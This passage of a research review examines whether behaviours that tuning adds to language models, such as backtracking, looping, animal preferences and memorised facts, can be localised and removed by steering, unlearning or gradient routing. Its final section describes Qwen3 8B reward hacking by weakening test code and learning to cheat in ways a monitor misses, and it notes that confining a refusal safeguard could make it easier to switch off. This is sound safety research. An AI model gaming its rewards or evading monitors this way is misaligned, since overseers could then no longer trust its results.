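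Ward and colleagues studied the same 8B student and base model, and the two sets of results are consistent. The base model can represent a signal that triggers backtracking in the student without having the mechanism to act on it. Hu and colleagues describe a circuit study by Park and colleagues that suggests the same. In that study, distillation produced a group of new attention heads, while reinforcement learning activated far fewer.

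Components that distillation adds could make an undesirable behaviour easier to localise and remove if they produce only that behaviour. But they may not be compact, and these experiments didn't locate or remove them. The experiments also measured successful reasoning, not its excesses. If the new heads carry both good reasoning and needless backtracking, removing them would undo the distillation.

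In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) froze Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used reinforcement learning to train a single vector added at the last layer. This closed over half of the accuracy gap between the original model and a fully trained one. The vector mostly made the model begin its answer with "To", and adding that word to the prompt produced about three quarters of the gain. Steering could likewise have closed some of the gap in the Open-Reasoner-Zero models by improving openings or formatting rather than reasoning.

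Sinii and colleagues also moved sets of trained vectors between base and instruction-tuned models. Vectors from the base model kept 55% to 94% of their usual benefit in the instruction-tuned versions, while vectors moved the other way kept only 28% to 38%. So vectors trained on a base model can remain useful after tuning, but tuned models seem to rely partly on things the base model lacks.

### Steering against overlong reasoning

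A direction for excess reflection is more useful if subtracting it leaves the answers correct. Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested this on the 1.5B R1 student in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They started from SEAL, an existing method that looks for paragraphs containing words such as "wait" or "alternatively" and contrasts their activations with those of paragraphs of ordinary working.

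The researchers suspected that many of these reflection paragraphs were poor examples, so they had the model continue ten times from the point where each one began. The same kind of reflection never recurred for 54% of the 541 paragraphs, and it recurred at least eight times out of ten for only 36. On average, reflection recurred in 16.7% of continuations.

Zhuang and colleagues explain why this matters with a simple model. Suppose a real commitment to reflect adds a fixed vector δ to the activations, and each example has probability p of containing such a commitment. The average difference between the examples and ordinary working is then about

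p̄ · δ

where p̄ is the average of p. With all 541 examples, p̄ is about 0.17, so most of the signal is missing and noise has more influence on the direction. With the 36 stable examples, p̄ is about 0.9. Random sets of 36 examples worked no better than the full set, so the improvement came from choosing better examples and not from using fewer.

The team built a direction from the stable examples and removed the parts most related to each question's subject. They then subtracted the direction at the start of reflective and similar paragraphs. The table shows the results on MATH-500, with each model's output limited to 4,096 tokens. The same direction also worked in two other 1.5B models with the same architecture.

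| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words before | Words after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 60.8% | 78.4% | 1,547 | 1,008 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning 1.5B | 66.2% | 81.6% | 1,660 | 1,147 |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | 72.6% | 81.2% | 1,323 | 1,016 |

In the R1 student, reflective keywords fell from 39.1 to 10.7 per answer. SEAL's direction reduced them about as much, but accuracy was only 73.4%. Asking the student to reflect less gave an accuracy of 67.2% and answers averaging 1,116 words.

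Accuracy rose when steering removed the behaviour, but the limit on output length probably explains part of the gain. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the unsteered student scored 18.2%, presumably because it often reached the limit before finishing. Steering raised accuracy by about 32 points at that limit, compared with about 18 points at the higher one. Without a length limit, the gain might shrink further or become a loss.

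The test settings may also matter. The unsteered student's 60.8% is far below the 93.4% that the same model scored on MATH-500 in the experiments on steering base models. Those experiments allowed fewer tokens, so the token limit can't explain the difference, but they used random sampling and an AI grader, while Zhuang and colleagues always took the most probable token and required an exact match. Their steering may therefore have fixed a weakness that other settings would have avoided.

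The transfer suggests that related models represent reflection similarly, but all three models already reason at length, and Zhuang and colleagues didn't test the direction on a base model. They also tested only mathematical ability, so they would not have noticed if a model stopped checking its work on unfamiliar problems.

### Loops and imperfect learning

Removing a behaviour by ablation assumes that something in the model produces it, but some faults may instead come from something the model failed to learn. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* that looping can arise this way. They tested reasoning models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination and counted a response as looping if it repeated a 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

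When the models always chose the most probable token, the 1.5B R1 student looped in 76% of its responses and the 32B student in 37%. OpenThinker3 1.5B, another distilled model, looped in 30%, while its teacher, QwQ 32B, looped in 4%. A perfect copy of the teacher would loop no more than the teacher does, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the students' extra looping to errors in learning. Most models also looped more on harder problems, which supports this explanation.

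They illustrate one mechanism with a small calculation. At some point in a solution, suppose the teacher takes the right next step with probability 1 − p and goes back to repeat something with probability p. Going back is easy to imitate. The right step is hard to recognise, and the student can't tell it apart from n − 1 other options. The best the student can do is give each of the n options a probability of

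(1 − p) / n

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the teacher gives the right step a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.14. Going back still has a probability of 0.3, so it becomes the student's most likely choice. If the student always takes the most probable option, it loops, going back each time it reaches the same point. A transformer that the team trained from scratch to find paths through graphs behaved similarly. It often returned to the start, and it reached the goal only 5.5% of the time, below the 20% expected from picking a path at random.

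This kind of loop has no dedicated component to remove. If an intervention stopped the student from ever going back, the five remaining options would each have a probability of 0.2. The student would stop looping but would take the right step only one time in five, because deleting a direction can't give it the ability to recognise that step.

A second mechanism behind the loops is easier to repair. The team trained another transformer on data in which every path was equally likely at first. It learned nearly equal probabilities, but its small errors persisted whenever it returned to the same choice. When it always took the most probable option, it followed the same few paths and succeeded 44% of the time. Random sampling raised this to about 99%, so the model had almost all the ability it needed. Training data that slightly discouraged repeated paths eliminated the loops.

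Loops are also self-reinforcing. The longer a real reasoning model repeats a passage, the higher the probability it assigns to continuing the repetition. This effect might well depend on a compact mechanism that researchers could weaken, even when a learning error started the loop. Pipis and colleagues didn't examine model internals, so that is an open question. Zhuang and colleagues may have weakened such loops unintentionally, since they tested a student that loops easily, under the setting most likely to produce loops, but they didn't report how often it looped.

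Pipis and colleagues didn't test pretrained base models either. They found that some instruction-tuned models barely looped while reasoning models from the same family looped heavily, so distillation can introduce looping or make it much worse. A fault that comes from tuning can therefore still lack a compact cause. This is a clear exception to the argument that whatever tuning adds is easy to remove.

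### Traits passed on through unrelated data

The strongest evidence for compactness in distilled models comes from subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to the trait. For example, researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it for sequences of numbers. They discard any that appear linked to cats and train the student, a copy of the original model, on the rest. The student then names cats as its favourite animal far more often than before.

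In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that a single direction carries much of this trait. They computed it by subtracting the original model's average activations from the student's, on number prompts that didn't mention cats. As training went on, this direction came to align with the shift that the cat instruction had caused in the teacher. Adding the direction to the original model's activations made the model prefer cats. To test removal, they reset the student's activations along this direction to the original model's values, as Minder and colleagues did with traces. This removed more than half of the preference, and over 80% when the teacher had learned its preference through fine-tuning instead of an instruction.

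The team also deleted the teacher's direction while the teacher was writing the numbers, and students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the trait. In a wider test covering 16 animals, the preferences that steering could induce in the original model were generally the ones that students learned.

This is localisation in the strict sense, since the same direction can produce the trait and remove much of it. But the trait may be this compact because of the teacher. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in roughly one direction, and a student that starts as the same model can imitate the teacher by learning that shift. Students also learned random directions that researchers added to a teacher, though these caused no recognisable trait. R1 differs from its students in size and architecture, and its way of reasoning involves much more than a preference for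 cats. Its students are more like those of Szablewski and colleagues, which came from different model families than their teachers and were unusually hard to interpret.

In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) gave the teacher a trait by adding a trained vector at a chosen range of layers. Training on numbers the teacher generated shifted the student's activations along the same vector, generally most strongly at the layers where the researchers had added it to the teacher. When they added the vector at later layers, the student's shift moved too. They also recovered much of the vector from the numbers alone, by freezing the original model and training a new vector to help it predict them. A developer might use this method to find a hidden trait in data before training on it. But Morgulis and Hewitt didn't delete the vector from the student, so they didn't test whether the trait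 could be removed at the layers where it left a trace.

The two teams disagree about when traits spread this way. Blank and colleagues saw no transfer of preferences when they trained all the student's weights instead of using LoRA, or when they used a plain optimiser that applies the same learning rate to every weight. Morgulis and Hewitt saw transfer in both cases, though the plain optimiser needed careful tuning. Their trained vectors were stronger than an instruction, which could explain the difference. The removal results come from LoRA students, so a trait that spreads through full fine-tuning might be harder to remove.

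### Base-model comparisons and side effects

The "original" models in the subliminal learning experiments are already instruction-tuned, so these experiments don't compare distilled models with base models. The table lists what each steering or ablation study covers.

| Study | Steered a pretrained base model? | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues, on reasoning habits | No | Frequency of each habit |
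| Ward and colleagues | Yes, by adding a direction | Frequency of "wait" and "hmm" |
| Venhoff and colleagues, on base models | Yes, by adding directions | Accuracy in mathematics |
| Sinii and colleagues | Yes, by adding vectors | Accuracy in mathematics |
| Zhuang and colleagues | No | Accuracy in mathematics, length and reflective words |
| Blank and colleagues | No | Strength of the trait |
| Morgulis and Hewitt | No | Strength of the trait and alignment with the vector |

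Only Zhuang and colleagues suppressed an unwanted habit and checked whether a useful ability survived. The studies that steered base models all added something to them. A fair test of removal would need a base model that already backtracks too much, and such models are rare. Researchers could approximate one by having a base model continue a partial solution from the distilled model, since a model may copy the habits of the text it continues. They could then subtract each model's own backtracking direction until backtracking fell by the same share in both, and compare how many problems each still solved without a tight length limit.

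## Unlearning experiments on fine-tuned and pretrained knowledge

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses something it learned, without retraining it from scratch. Most experiments try to remove facts, such as where a person was born. Pretrained models know many facts, so researchers can compare removing those with removing facts learned in fine-tuning. This comparison is harder for many bad behaviours because base models rarely show them. Fine-tuned facts usually disappear faster than pretrained ones, and sometimes with less damage. But the fine-tuned facts in these experiments tend to be rare and unconnected to anything else, which seems to explain much of the difference.

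### How unlearning works

Researchers choose a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains examples of what it should keep. Ideally, the model would end up behaving as if it had never seen the forget set. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse by making the answers in the forget set less probable. It can ruin the whole model if it goes on too long. Gradient difference reduces this risk by also training on the retain set. It minimises

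−L_forget + λ·L_retain

where the two L terms are the ordinary training losses on each set and λ sets the importance of retention.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) instead weakens the push as the answer fades. If r is the answer's current probability divided by its original one, NPO multiplies the gradient-ascent step by

2r^β / (1 + r^β)

With β = 1, this factor is 1 at the start and about 0.18 once the answer has a tenth of its original probability.

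Facts are an imperfect stand-in for behaviours. A fact has a definite question and answer, whereas flattery can appear in any conversation, so no list of examples covers it. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) distinguishes removing memorised examples from removing a capability for a similar reason. A LessWrong post, *critique of machine unlearning*, describes concrete facts as a more plausible target than harmful capabilities, which often have good uses too. Even a removed fact may return by inference, since a model that has lost "zebras are animals" can work it out from "zebras are mammals" and "mammals are animals".

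### Real and invented people and landmarks

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, made the most direct comparison. They studied two models that answer questions about images, LLaVA-1.5 7B and Qwen3-VL 8B. They tested pretrained knowledge with real people and landmarks. To test fine-tuned knowledge, they fine-tuned the models with LoRA on 40 fictitious people and 40 fictitious landmarks.

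They then applied NPO to both kinds of knowledge with identical settings and tracked performance on questions with images. In both models, performance dropped sharply on the fictitious people and landmarks during the first pass through the data, but declined much more slowly on the real ones. The gap was smaller when averaged across eight unlearning methods, because some removed almost nothing and others made the model collapse.

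These curves show only how fast the models forgot. Chew and colleagues don't report how much of the knowledge meant to be kept survived in the matched comparison, so the models may have forgotten fine-tuned knowledge sooner without losing less of their other knowledge. They do report retention for real concepts, which also included car brands and fruits. The table shows Qwen3-VL's accuracy on multiple-choice questions with images.

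| Method | Concepts to forget | Concepts to keep |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 87% |
| NPO | 69% | 65% |
| SCRUB | 3% | 84% |

NPO was not selective at all and ranked last of nine methods on both models. SCRUB, which trains the model to differ from a copy of itself on the forget set and match it on the retain set, did far better. But the model still answered 41% of text questions that named the forgotten concepts, down from 86%. It scored 3% on image questions, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it was probably avoiding the right answer or failing to give a usable one. The difficulty of removing pretrained knowledge depends on the method and the test.

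Chew and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that removing pretrained knowledge has a cost. If a model learned a fact in fine-tuning, restoring the original weights removes the fact and leaves everything the original model knew intact. A pretrained fact requires moving away from those weights. Let γ be how far the model's score on the fact must fall, and K the most that score can change per unit of movement in the weights. The weights must then move by at least γ/K. The team assumes that moving a distance d costs at least μd²/2 in retained knowledge, minus a possible gain of at most ε₀d. If ε₀ is small enough, the total cost is at least

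μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

With K = 1, μ = 0.4 and ε₀ = 0.05, the minimum cost rises from 0.025 at γ = 0.5 to 0.15 at γ = 1, so thorough removal has a disproportionately higher minimum cost.

The argument is close to circular because it relies on the assumption that movement in any direction carries this penalty, which Chew and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. Restoring the original weights also discards anything else worth keeping from fine-tuning, which is the same problem as subtracting the whole weight change in section 2.

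### Damage to general ability

Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025), in *PULSE*, measured the side effects of unlearning both fine-tuned and pretrained knowledge. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 13B on 100 fictional people and tried to make it forget 50 of them. Separately, they tried to make the original model forget 20 of 45 celebrities it knew well. Unlearning the fictional people lowered scores on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, by at most about 10%, while unlearning the celebrities lowered them by over 90%.

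This large difference doesn't show that fine-tuned facts are easy to remove selectively. In one test, gradient ascent cut accuracy on image questions about people the model was meant to forget from 78% to 10%, but also cut accuracy on those about people it was meant to remember from 70% to 15%. Its MMBench score fell only from 75.1 to 71.1. The method therefore seems to have removed much of what the model had learned about both groups, while leaving its general abilities mostly intact.

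The damage also depended on the procedure. When Kawakami and colleagues left the component connecting the image encoder to the language model unchanged, MMBench fell to 48.8. When they removed the 50 fictional people in five rounds of ten, general ability almost disappeared. They mention using LoRA in the experiments on fictional people but not in the celebrity experiment, so the experiments may also have differed in which weights could change.

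*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* found that two common setups for fine-tuning facts into models substantially reduced the models' ability to follow instructions before any unlearning began. A study that measures side effects only from the start of unlearning would miss this damage.

### The same facts with and without fine-tuning

Real and fictional people differ in more than when the model learned about them. Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Anatomy of Unlearning* by using the same real facts throughout. They tried to remove facts about cities from Llama 3.1 8B before and after fine-tuning it with LoRA on 28,600 facts it mostly already knew. They separately tested the least and most popular 5% of the city facts, judging popularity by links between Wikipedia pages. The table gives the results for gradient ascent, with scores based on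 word overlap with the right answer.

| Facts to forget | Fine-tuned first? | Score on facts to forget | Score on facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | No | 0.69 → 0.48 | 0.87 → 0.72 |
| Rare | Yes | 0.99 → 0.35 | 0.99 → 0.93 |
| Popular | No | 0.77 → 0.92 | 0.87 → 0.86 |
| Popular | Yes | 0.94 → 0.21 | 0.99 → 0.73 |

Fine-tuning a model before unlearning rare facts led to more forgetting of those facts and less damage to retained ones. Gradient difference lowered the score on rare facts by about 0.23 both with and without prior fine-tuning, but the score on retained facts fell by 0.09 without it and by only 0.003 with it. Gradient ascent did more than undo the fine-tuning, because the final score of 0.35 was well below the original model's 0.69.

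This is the best evidence here that fine-tuning itself helps. However, the fine-tuning data included the facts to keep as well as those to forget, and training on the facts to keep may have protected them. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer fine-tuned only on the unwanted facts.

The results for popular facts are harder to interpret. Without prior fine-tuning, unlearning improved the model's score on the facts it was supposed to forget. Borisiuk and colleagues suggest that unlearning acted as further training on familiar material. With prior fine-tuning, the model forgot these facts but also lost about a quarter of its score on the facts it was supposed to keep. Scores on two tests of general ability changed by no more than 3% in any of the experiments, so the damage was mostly to related facts.

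### Rare and frequent facts

Popularity also matters when models have been fine-tuned on every fact. *The Silence of the Facts* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 models on all 11,600 facts in a different collection before removing any. The 8B model scored 41% on retained facts after gradient ascent was used to remove the most popular tenth, and 87% after it was used to remove the rarest tenth. On retained facts about the same subjects as the forgotten ones, it scored 32% and 84%, respectively.

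Before this fine-tuning, the 8B model scored 0.54 on popular facts and 0.05 on rare ones, so it already contained many of the popular facts but learned most of the rare ones during fine-tuning. The result could reflect where the knowledge came from, how common it was, or both.

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025, *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*) separated the effect of frequency from that of training stage by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on 10,000 fictitious biographies, some of which appeared ten times as often as the others. They then trained the models to stop answering questions about one attribute, such as a person's employer. In the smallest model, accuracy on these questions fell below 20% for both frequent and rare biographies. But when the model had to complete a biography, its accuracy was about 20 percentage points higher for the frequent ones. All the biographies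 came from the same training stage, so frequency alone made the knowledge harder to remove.

A similar pattern appeared in OLMo 7B, whose pretraining data is public. The experiment compared rare and frequent facts, such as capital cities and book authors, with the frequent ones appearing at least 100 times as often in that data. When unlearning reduced other abilities by a similar amount, the model forgot rare facts more thoroughly than frequent ones. Pretrained knowledge can therefore be relatively easy to remove if the model rarely encountered it.

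### Facts learned alongside others

In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) kept the facts and training stage constant and changed only how the facts were written. They fine-tuned models on 862 facts about 100 fictional people, written either as separate sentences or as short biographies, and then tried to remove about 100 of the facts.

The measure compares how quickly the target and retained knowledge decline during unlearning. A score of 0.5 means both decline at the same rate, and a higher score means more selective removal. The table gives the results for gradient ascent using several new wordings of each fact.

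| Training text | Facts to forget | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sentences | Scattered facts | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Biographies | Scattered facts | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Biographies | Everything about 12 people | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Biographies made of separate sentences | Scattered facts | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Unlearning was no longer selective when the facts were mixed into biographies. Some selectivity returned when the model had to forget whole people, or when each biography was written as a list of separate sentences. Fine-tuned facts can therefore be hard to remove selectively if the model learned them together with facts worth keeping. Learning them together could produce the kind of overlap that caused damage in the calculation in section 2, although Wu and colleagues didn't examine activations.

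Much pretraining text resembles the biographies more than the separate sentences. Some pretrained knowledge also seems more entangled than the rest. *GONE* (2026) found that commonsense relations were harder to remove than specific facts from Wikidata, an online database, which it attributes to commonsense knowledge being more deeply embedded.

More exposure to a fact doesn't always make it harder to remove. In 44 of 48 comparisons, removal was at least as selective in models that had seen each fact in several wordings as in models that had seen only one. Training on varied wordings may help unlearning generalise beyond the exact sentences in the forget set.

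### Recent knowledge and the choice of method

The available evidence suggests that recency does not explain why fine-tuned knowledge is easier to remove. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned five base models on four datasets in sequence: general instructions, fictional authors, mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. They varied the position of the refusals in the sequence, then tried to make the models unlearn them.

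Unlearning was slowest when the refusals came last in fine-tuning in 13 of 15 combinations of model and method. In Llama 3.1 8B, gradient ascent reduced the average log-probability of refusing by 2.9 when the refusals came last, compared with 7.2 to 14.9 when they came earlier. Later training may have weakened the refusals, but that can't fully explain the difference, because some models that started unlearning with nearly identical predictions still diverged. The experiment is especially relevant because it removed a behaviour instead of facts, but it compared stages of fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that pretrained behaviours would be easier to remove.

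The choice of unlearning method can also make one kind of knowledge appear easier to remove. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared standard unlearning with knowledge editing, which changes a model's answer to a particular question. They used editing to replace the original answers with "I don't know". The tests on Llama 2 7B covered general knowledge from pretraining and facts from invented contracts learned in fine-tuning. Before removal, the model's word-overlap scores were 0.82 on the general knowledge and 1.0 on the contracts. The table shows the scores after removal.

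| Method | Pretrained, forget | Pretrained, keep | Fine-tuned, forget | Fine-tuned, keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit (editing) | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Preference training | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.86 |

AlphaEdit worked best on pretrained facts, but it destroyed most of the knowledge about the fine-tuned contracts that the model was meant to keep. Preference training towards "I don't know" answers worked best on the contracts. With the better method for each, the model lost about 90% of its score on the pretrained facts it was meant to forget and 82% on the fine-tuned ones, while keeping roughly 85% of its score on the facts it was meant to retain in both cases. Other studies may therefore have found fine-tuned knowledge much easier to remove partly because they used methods that suit it. However, the two sets of facts were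 very different, and after AlphaEdit the model sometimes produced strange words instead of a sensible refusal.

### Whether fine-tuning is what makes the difference

The evidence that rarity and isolation make knowledge easier to remove is stronger than the evidence that fine-tuning itself does. Krishnan and colleagues changed only frequency, and Wu and colleagues changed only the text around each fact; both changes affected removal. None of these experiments supports recency as an explanation. The experiment on city facts suggests that fine-tuning itself has some benefit, but rehearsal of the retained facts could account for it.

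Flattery learned in ordinary post-training may be common and hard to separate from useful habits, since a model learns both from the same conversations. Success in unlearning invented facts is therefore weak evidence that flattery can be removed, even though both come from tuning.

Fast forgetting is also different from localised storage. Suppose a model's preference for the right answer is the sum of n equal weights, and each unlearning step lowers every weight by η. If the preference starts at m, it reaches zero after

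m / (nη)

steps. With m = 1 and η = 0.01, this takes 100 steps if the preference depends on one weight and 10 if it is spread over ten. Spread-out knowledge disappears faster in this example. Knowledge can also disappear quickly because m was small to begin with, so the steep curves for fictitious people and landmarks don't show that fine-tuning stored them in a small part of the model.

One method Chew and colleagues tested, MANU, deletes neurons that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set. On real concepts in Qwen3-VL, it reduced accuracy on multiple-choice image questions from 89% to 50% for concepts to forget and from 87% to 76% for concepts to keep. They left MANU out of their averaged comparison of pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge. Applying it to both and counting the neurons it must delete to cause the same amount of forgetting would test localisation more directly.

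A model can stop giving an answer without losing the knowledge behind it. After Krishnan and colleagues trained their small models to reply "I don't know", the models could still complete the biographies with at least 98% accuracy.

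## Training methods that confine a behaviour to chosen parts of the model

Researchers can decide in advance which part of the model will learn a behaviour, rather than searching for it after training. Concentrating a behaviour in this way generally makes it easier to remove. However, most of the successful methods also train the rest of the model to work without the removable part, so concentration may not fully explain the improvement. These experiments also compare ways of training rather than base models with tuned ones.

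### Compressing a fine-tuned behaviour

Lin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, tried to squeeze everything a model learned in fine-tuning into as few weights as possible. They write the tuned weights as

W = W_base + M ⊙ ΔW

Here ΔW is the change from fine-tuning, M is a mask of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. A 1 keeps the change to a weight, and a 0 restores the original weight. The team calls the surviving changes a sparse carrier. The mask opens or closes whole rows and columns, so a change survives only if its row and column are both open. If half the rows and half the columns are open, a quarter of the changes survive.

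Training searches for the mask with the fewest open rows and columns that keeps the task loss below a set limit. The pressure to close more rows and columns grows while the loss is under the limit and eases when the loss goes over it. ΔW trains throughout, so the behaviour can move into the weights that remain.

Models learned to answer "I don't know" to every instruction in one task and to reply in Shakespearean English in another. A judge scored the Shakespearean English from 0 to 5. The starting models were chat or reasoning models, not base models.

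| Model | Fixed response: mask closed | Fixed response: rate kept | Shakespeare: mask closed | Shakespeare: score, ordinary → confined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 78% | 97.5% | 41% | 0.79 → 0.44 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 73% | 99% | 55% | 1.73 → 0.98 |
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 100% | 50% | 1.75 → 1.18 |
| Vicuna 7B | 38% | 100% | 30% | 0.80 → 0.26 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that style is more spread out than a fixed response. They allowed the loss to rise by 30% for the fixed response but only 1% for the style, so the difference in sparsity is not a fair comparison. But even under the tighter limit, the confined models lost between a third and two thirds of their style score. Closing more of the mask would probably have lowered the score further, so the conclusion seems right.

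Deleting a carrier is trivial because setting M to zero restores the original model, just as subtracting all of ΔW would. In a harder test, the team changed only the model's input, not its weights, and measured how far its predictions remained from the original model's. In R1-Distill-Llama 8B, the KL divergence after this intervention was 1.04 for the confined fixed response and 4.15 for the ordinarily tuned one. For Shakespearean style, it was 0.53 and 1.09. The confined models also ended closer to the original in all four comparisons where the trained behaviour was refusing harmful requests, so confining a safeguard could make it easier to switch off.

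In R1-Distill-Llama, the fixed-response result is more convincing than the Shakespeare result, because the confined model's predictions were almost identical to the ordinary model's before the intervention. The confined Shakespeare model had already lost over 40% of its style score by that point, so it probably started closer to the original model.

Neither result shows that confinement reduces side effects. Reversing the Shakespearean style lowered the confined R1-Distill-Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 55.4% to 37.4%, and Mistral's from 55.4% to 42.3%. The other two models' scores changed by less than two points. Lin and colleagues don't report MMLU scores for ordinarily tuned models after the intervention.

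### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, restricted this by masking the gradients, the signals that tell each weight how to change. In its simplest form, the update to a weight θⱼ from an example x is

θⱼ ← θⱼ − η · mⱼ(x) · ∂L(x)/∂θⱼ

where η is the learning rate, L is the loss and mⱼ(x) is 1 if the example may change that weight and 0 if it may not. The model still uses all its weights to make predictions. After training, researchers delete the weights reserved for the unwanted material.

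The team first tried this on a 28-million-parameter model of children's stories, treating any story that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands as unwanted. They added neurons to the model, directed the learning from key words in the unwanted stories into these neurons, deleted them, and briefly retrained the model on other stories. When some of the unwanted stories had no label, this removed more of the unwanted material than filtering, which trains a new model without the labelled stories. When every story had the right label, filtering made the unwanted material hardest to relearn. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and this decline grew with the amount of data routed.

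Routing can work better than filtering because of an effect the team calls absorption. Once training on labelled examples has built a feature in the reserved part, the model also uses that feature on similar unlabelled examples, so it is less likely to learn the same thing elsewhere. In a 303-million-parameter model, the team routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the residual stream, but the words most aligned with that dimension came to include "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

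Deleting the confined material also damaged general performance. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the team routed 20 words related to virology to chosen neurons. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general web text. A short round of training on general text repaired most of the general damage. Even after further training on two virology examples, the loss was 0.18 higher than before the deletion on virology text and 0.03 higher on general text.

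### Removable parts built during pretraining

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, dealt with this damage during training by switching the reserved weights off while the model learned from a sample of text known to be harmless. The rest of the model therefore had to work without them. They pretrained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology.

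After deletion, the model performed as well on general topics as an ordinary model trained with about 5% less compute. When the team retrained it on biology, it took 350 steps to match a model that had kept its biology knowledge. A model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment also took 350 steps. A model whose biology knowledge had been removed with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles the internal representations of unwanted text, took only 50.

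They measured absorption more exactly in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted language. When a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, the remaining weights learned about as much Spanish from those 144 million unlabelled tokens as they would have from 965,000 tokens (0.7% as many) in ordinary training. Larger models leaked less, though the largest in this test had only 64 million parameters.

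Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave an 800-million-parameter model separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Removing a module had nearly the same effect as training a separate model without that subject, and the resulting model resisted relearning much better than one treated with ordinary unlearning. The pattern held in models of up to 5 billion parameters. The team measured ability only through loss, and they don't know whether later chat training would preserve the separation.

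Memorised text is harder to confine completely. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) reserved neurons for stories that appeared many times in the training data. With those neurons removed, the model performed about as well on new stories as an ordinary model. But its loss on the repeated stories, which is close to zero in a model that has memorised them, rose to only about 66% of the level in a model that has not. Some memorisation therefore remained in the shared neurons.

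These experiments count against a simple version of the claim that tuned models are easier to repair than base models, because knowledge from pretraining can be easy to remove if pretraining confined it to a separate part of the model.

### Moving knowledge out of a pretrained model

Most existing models have no separate part that holds hazardous knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes REX, a method meant to add one to trained mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. REX copies the experts that the router picks unusually often for hazardous text. Further training on hazardous text can then change only the copies, while training on general text runs without them. The original experts, no longer trained on hazardous text, gradually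 lose what they learned from it. REX then deletes the copies.

In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deletion lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous biology by 48.4 percentage points and changed MMLU accuracy by less than 3 points. Some of the hazardous knowledge remained in the original experts and in parts that the relocation never trained, such as attention, so the team used a light round of RMU to remove it.

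Fine-tuning the REX model on 250 million tokens of ordinary data raised its accuracy on hazardous biology from 32.4% to 42.8%. In a model treated with RMU alone, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original 83.2%. But REX puts the removable experts back during fine-tuning and deletes them again at the end, so they can collect whatever the model relearns. The result is therefore useful to a developer who wants to continue training before release, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if someone fine-tuned the released model, which no longer has those experts.

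### Routing bad behaviour during fine-tuning

The closest test of undesirable behaviour is in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026). It studies reward hacking, where a model earns reward in reinforcement learning in a way its developers didn't intend. Qwen3 8B had to solve arithmetic puzzles and return its solution with the code that tests it, so it could earn the reward either by solving the puzzle or by weakening the test. An automatic monitor detected one kind of cheating and missed the others.

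GRAFT freezes the model's original weights and adds two small sets of neurons, called adapters, to every layer, one of which can be removed. When a monitor flags an answer, training on that answer updates only the removable adapter. Training on any other answer updates both. The training also includes separate programming problems, with the removable adapter switched off.

| Qwen3 8B | Cheating | Puzzles solved when cheating was impossible |
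|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% | 60% |
| After GRAFT and deletion of the adapter | 1.6% | 79% |

Before the deletion, the model cheated detectably in up to 38% of answers. When training instead penalised detected cheating, the model learned to cheat in a way the monitor missed, and did so in about 26% of answers.

Some of this success may have little to do with concentrating the behaviour in chosen parts of the model. The model was already earning rewards by cheating in the detectable way, so training put little pressure on it to find other ways, and there were few undetected cases to remove. A simpler method, telling the model to cheat during training and then dropping the instruction, worked as well as GRAFT when only half the puzzles allowed cheating.

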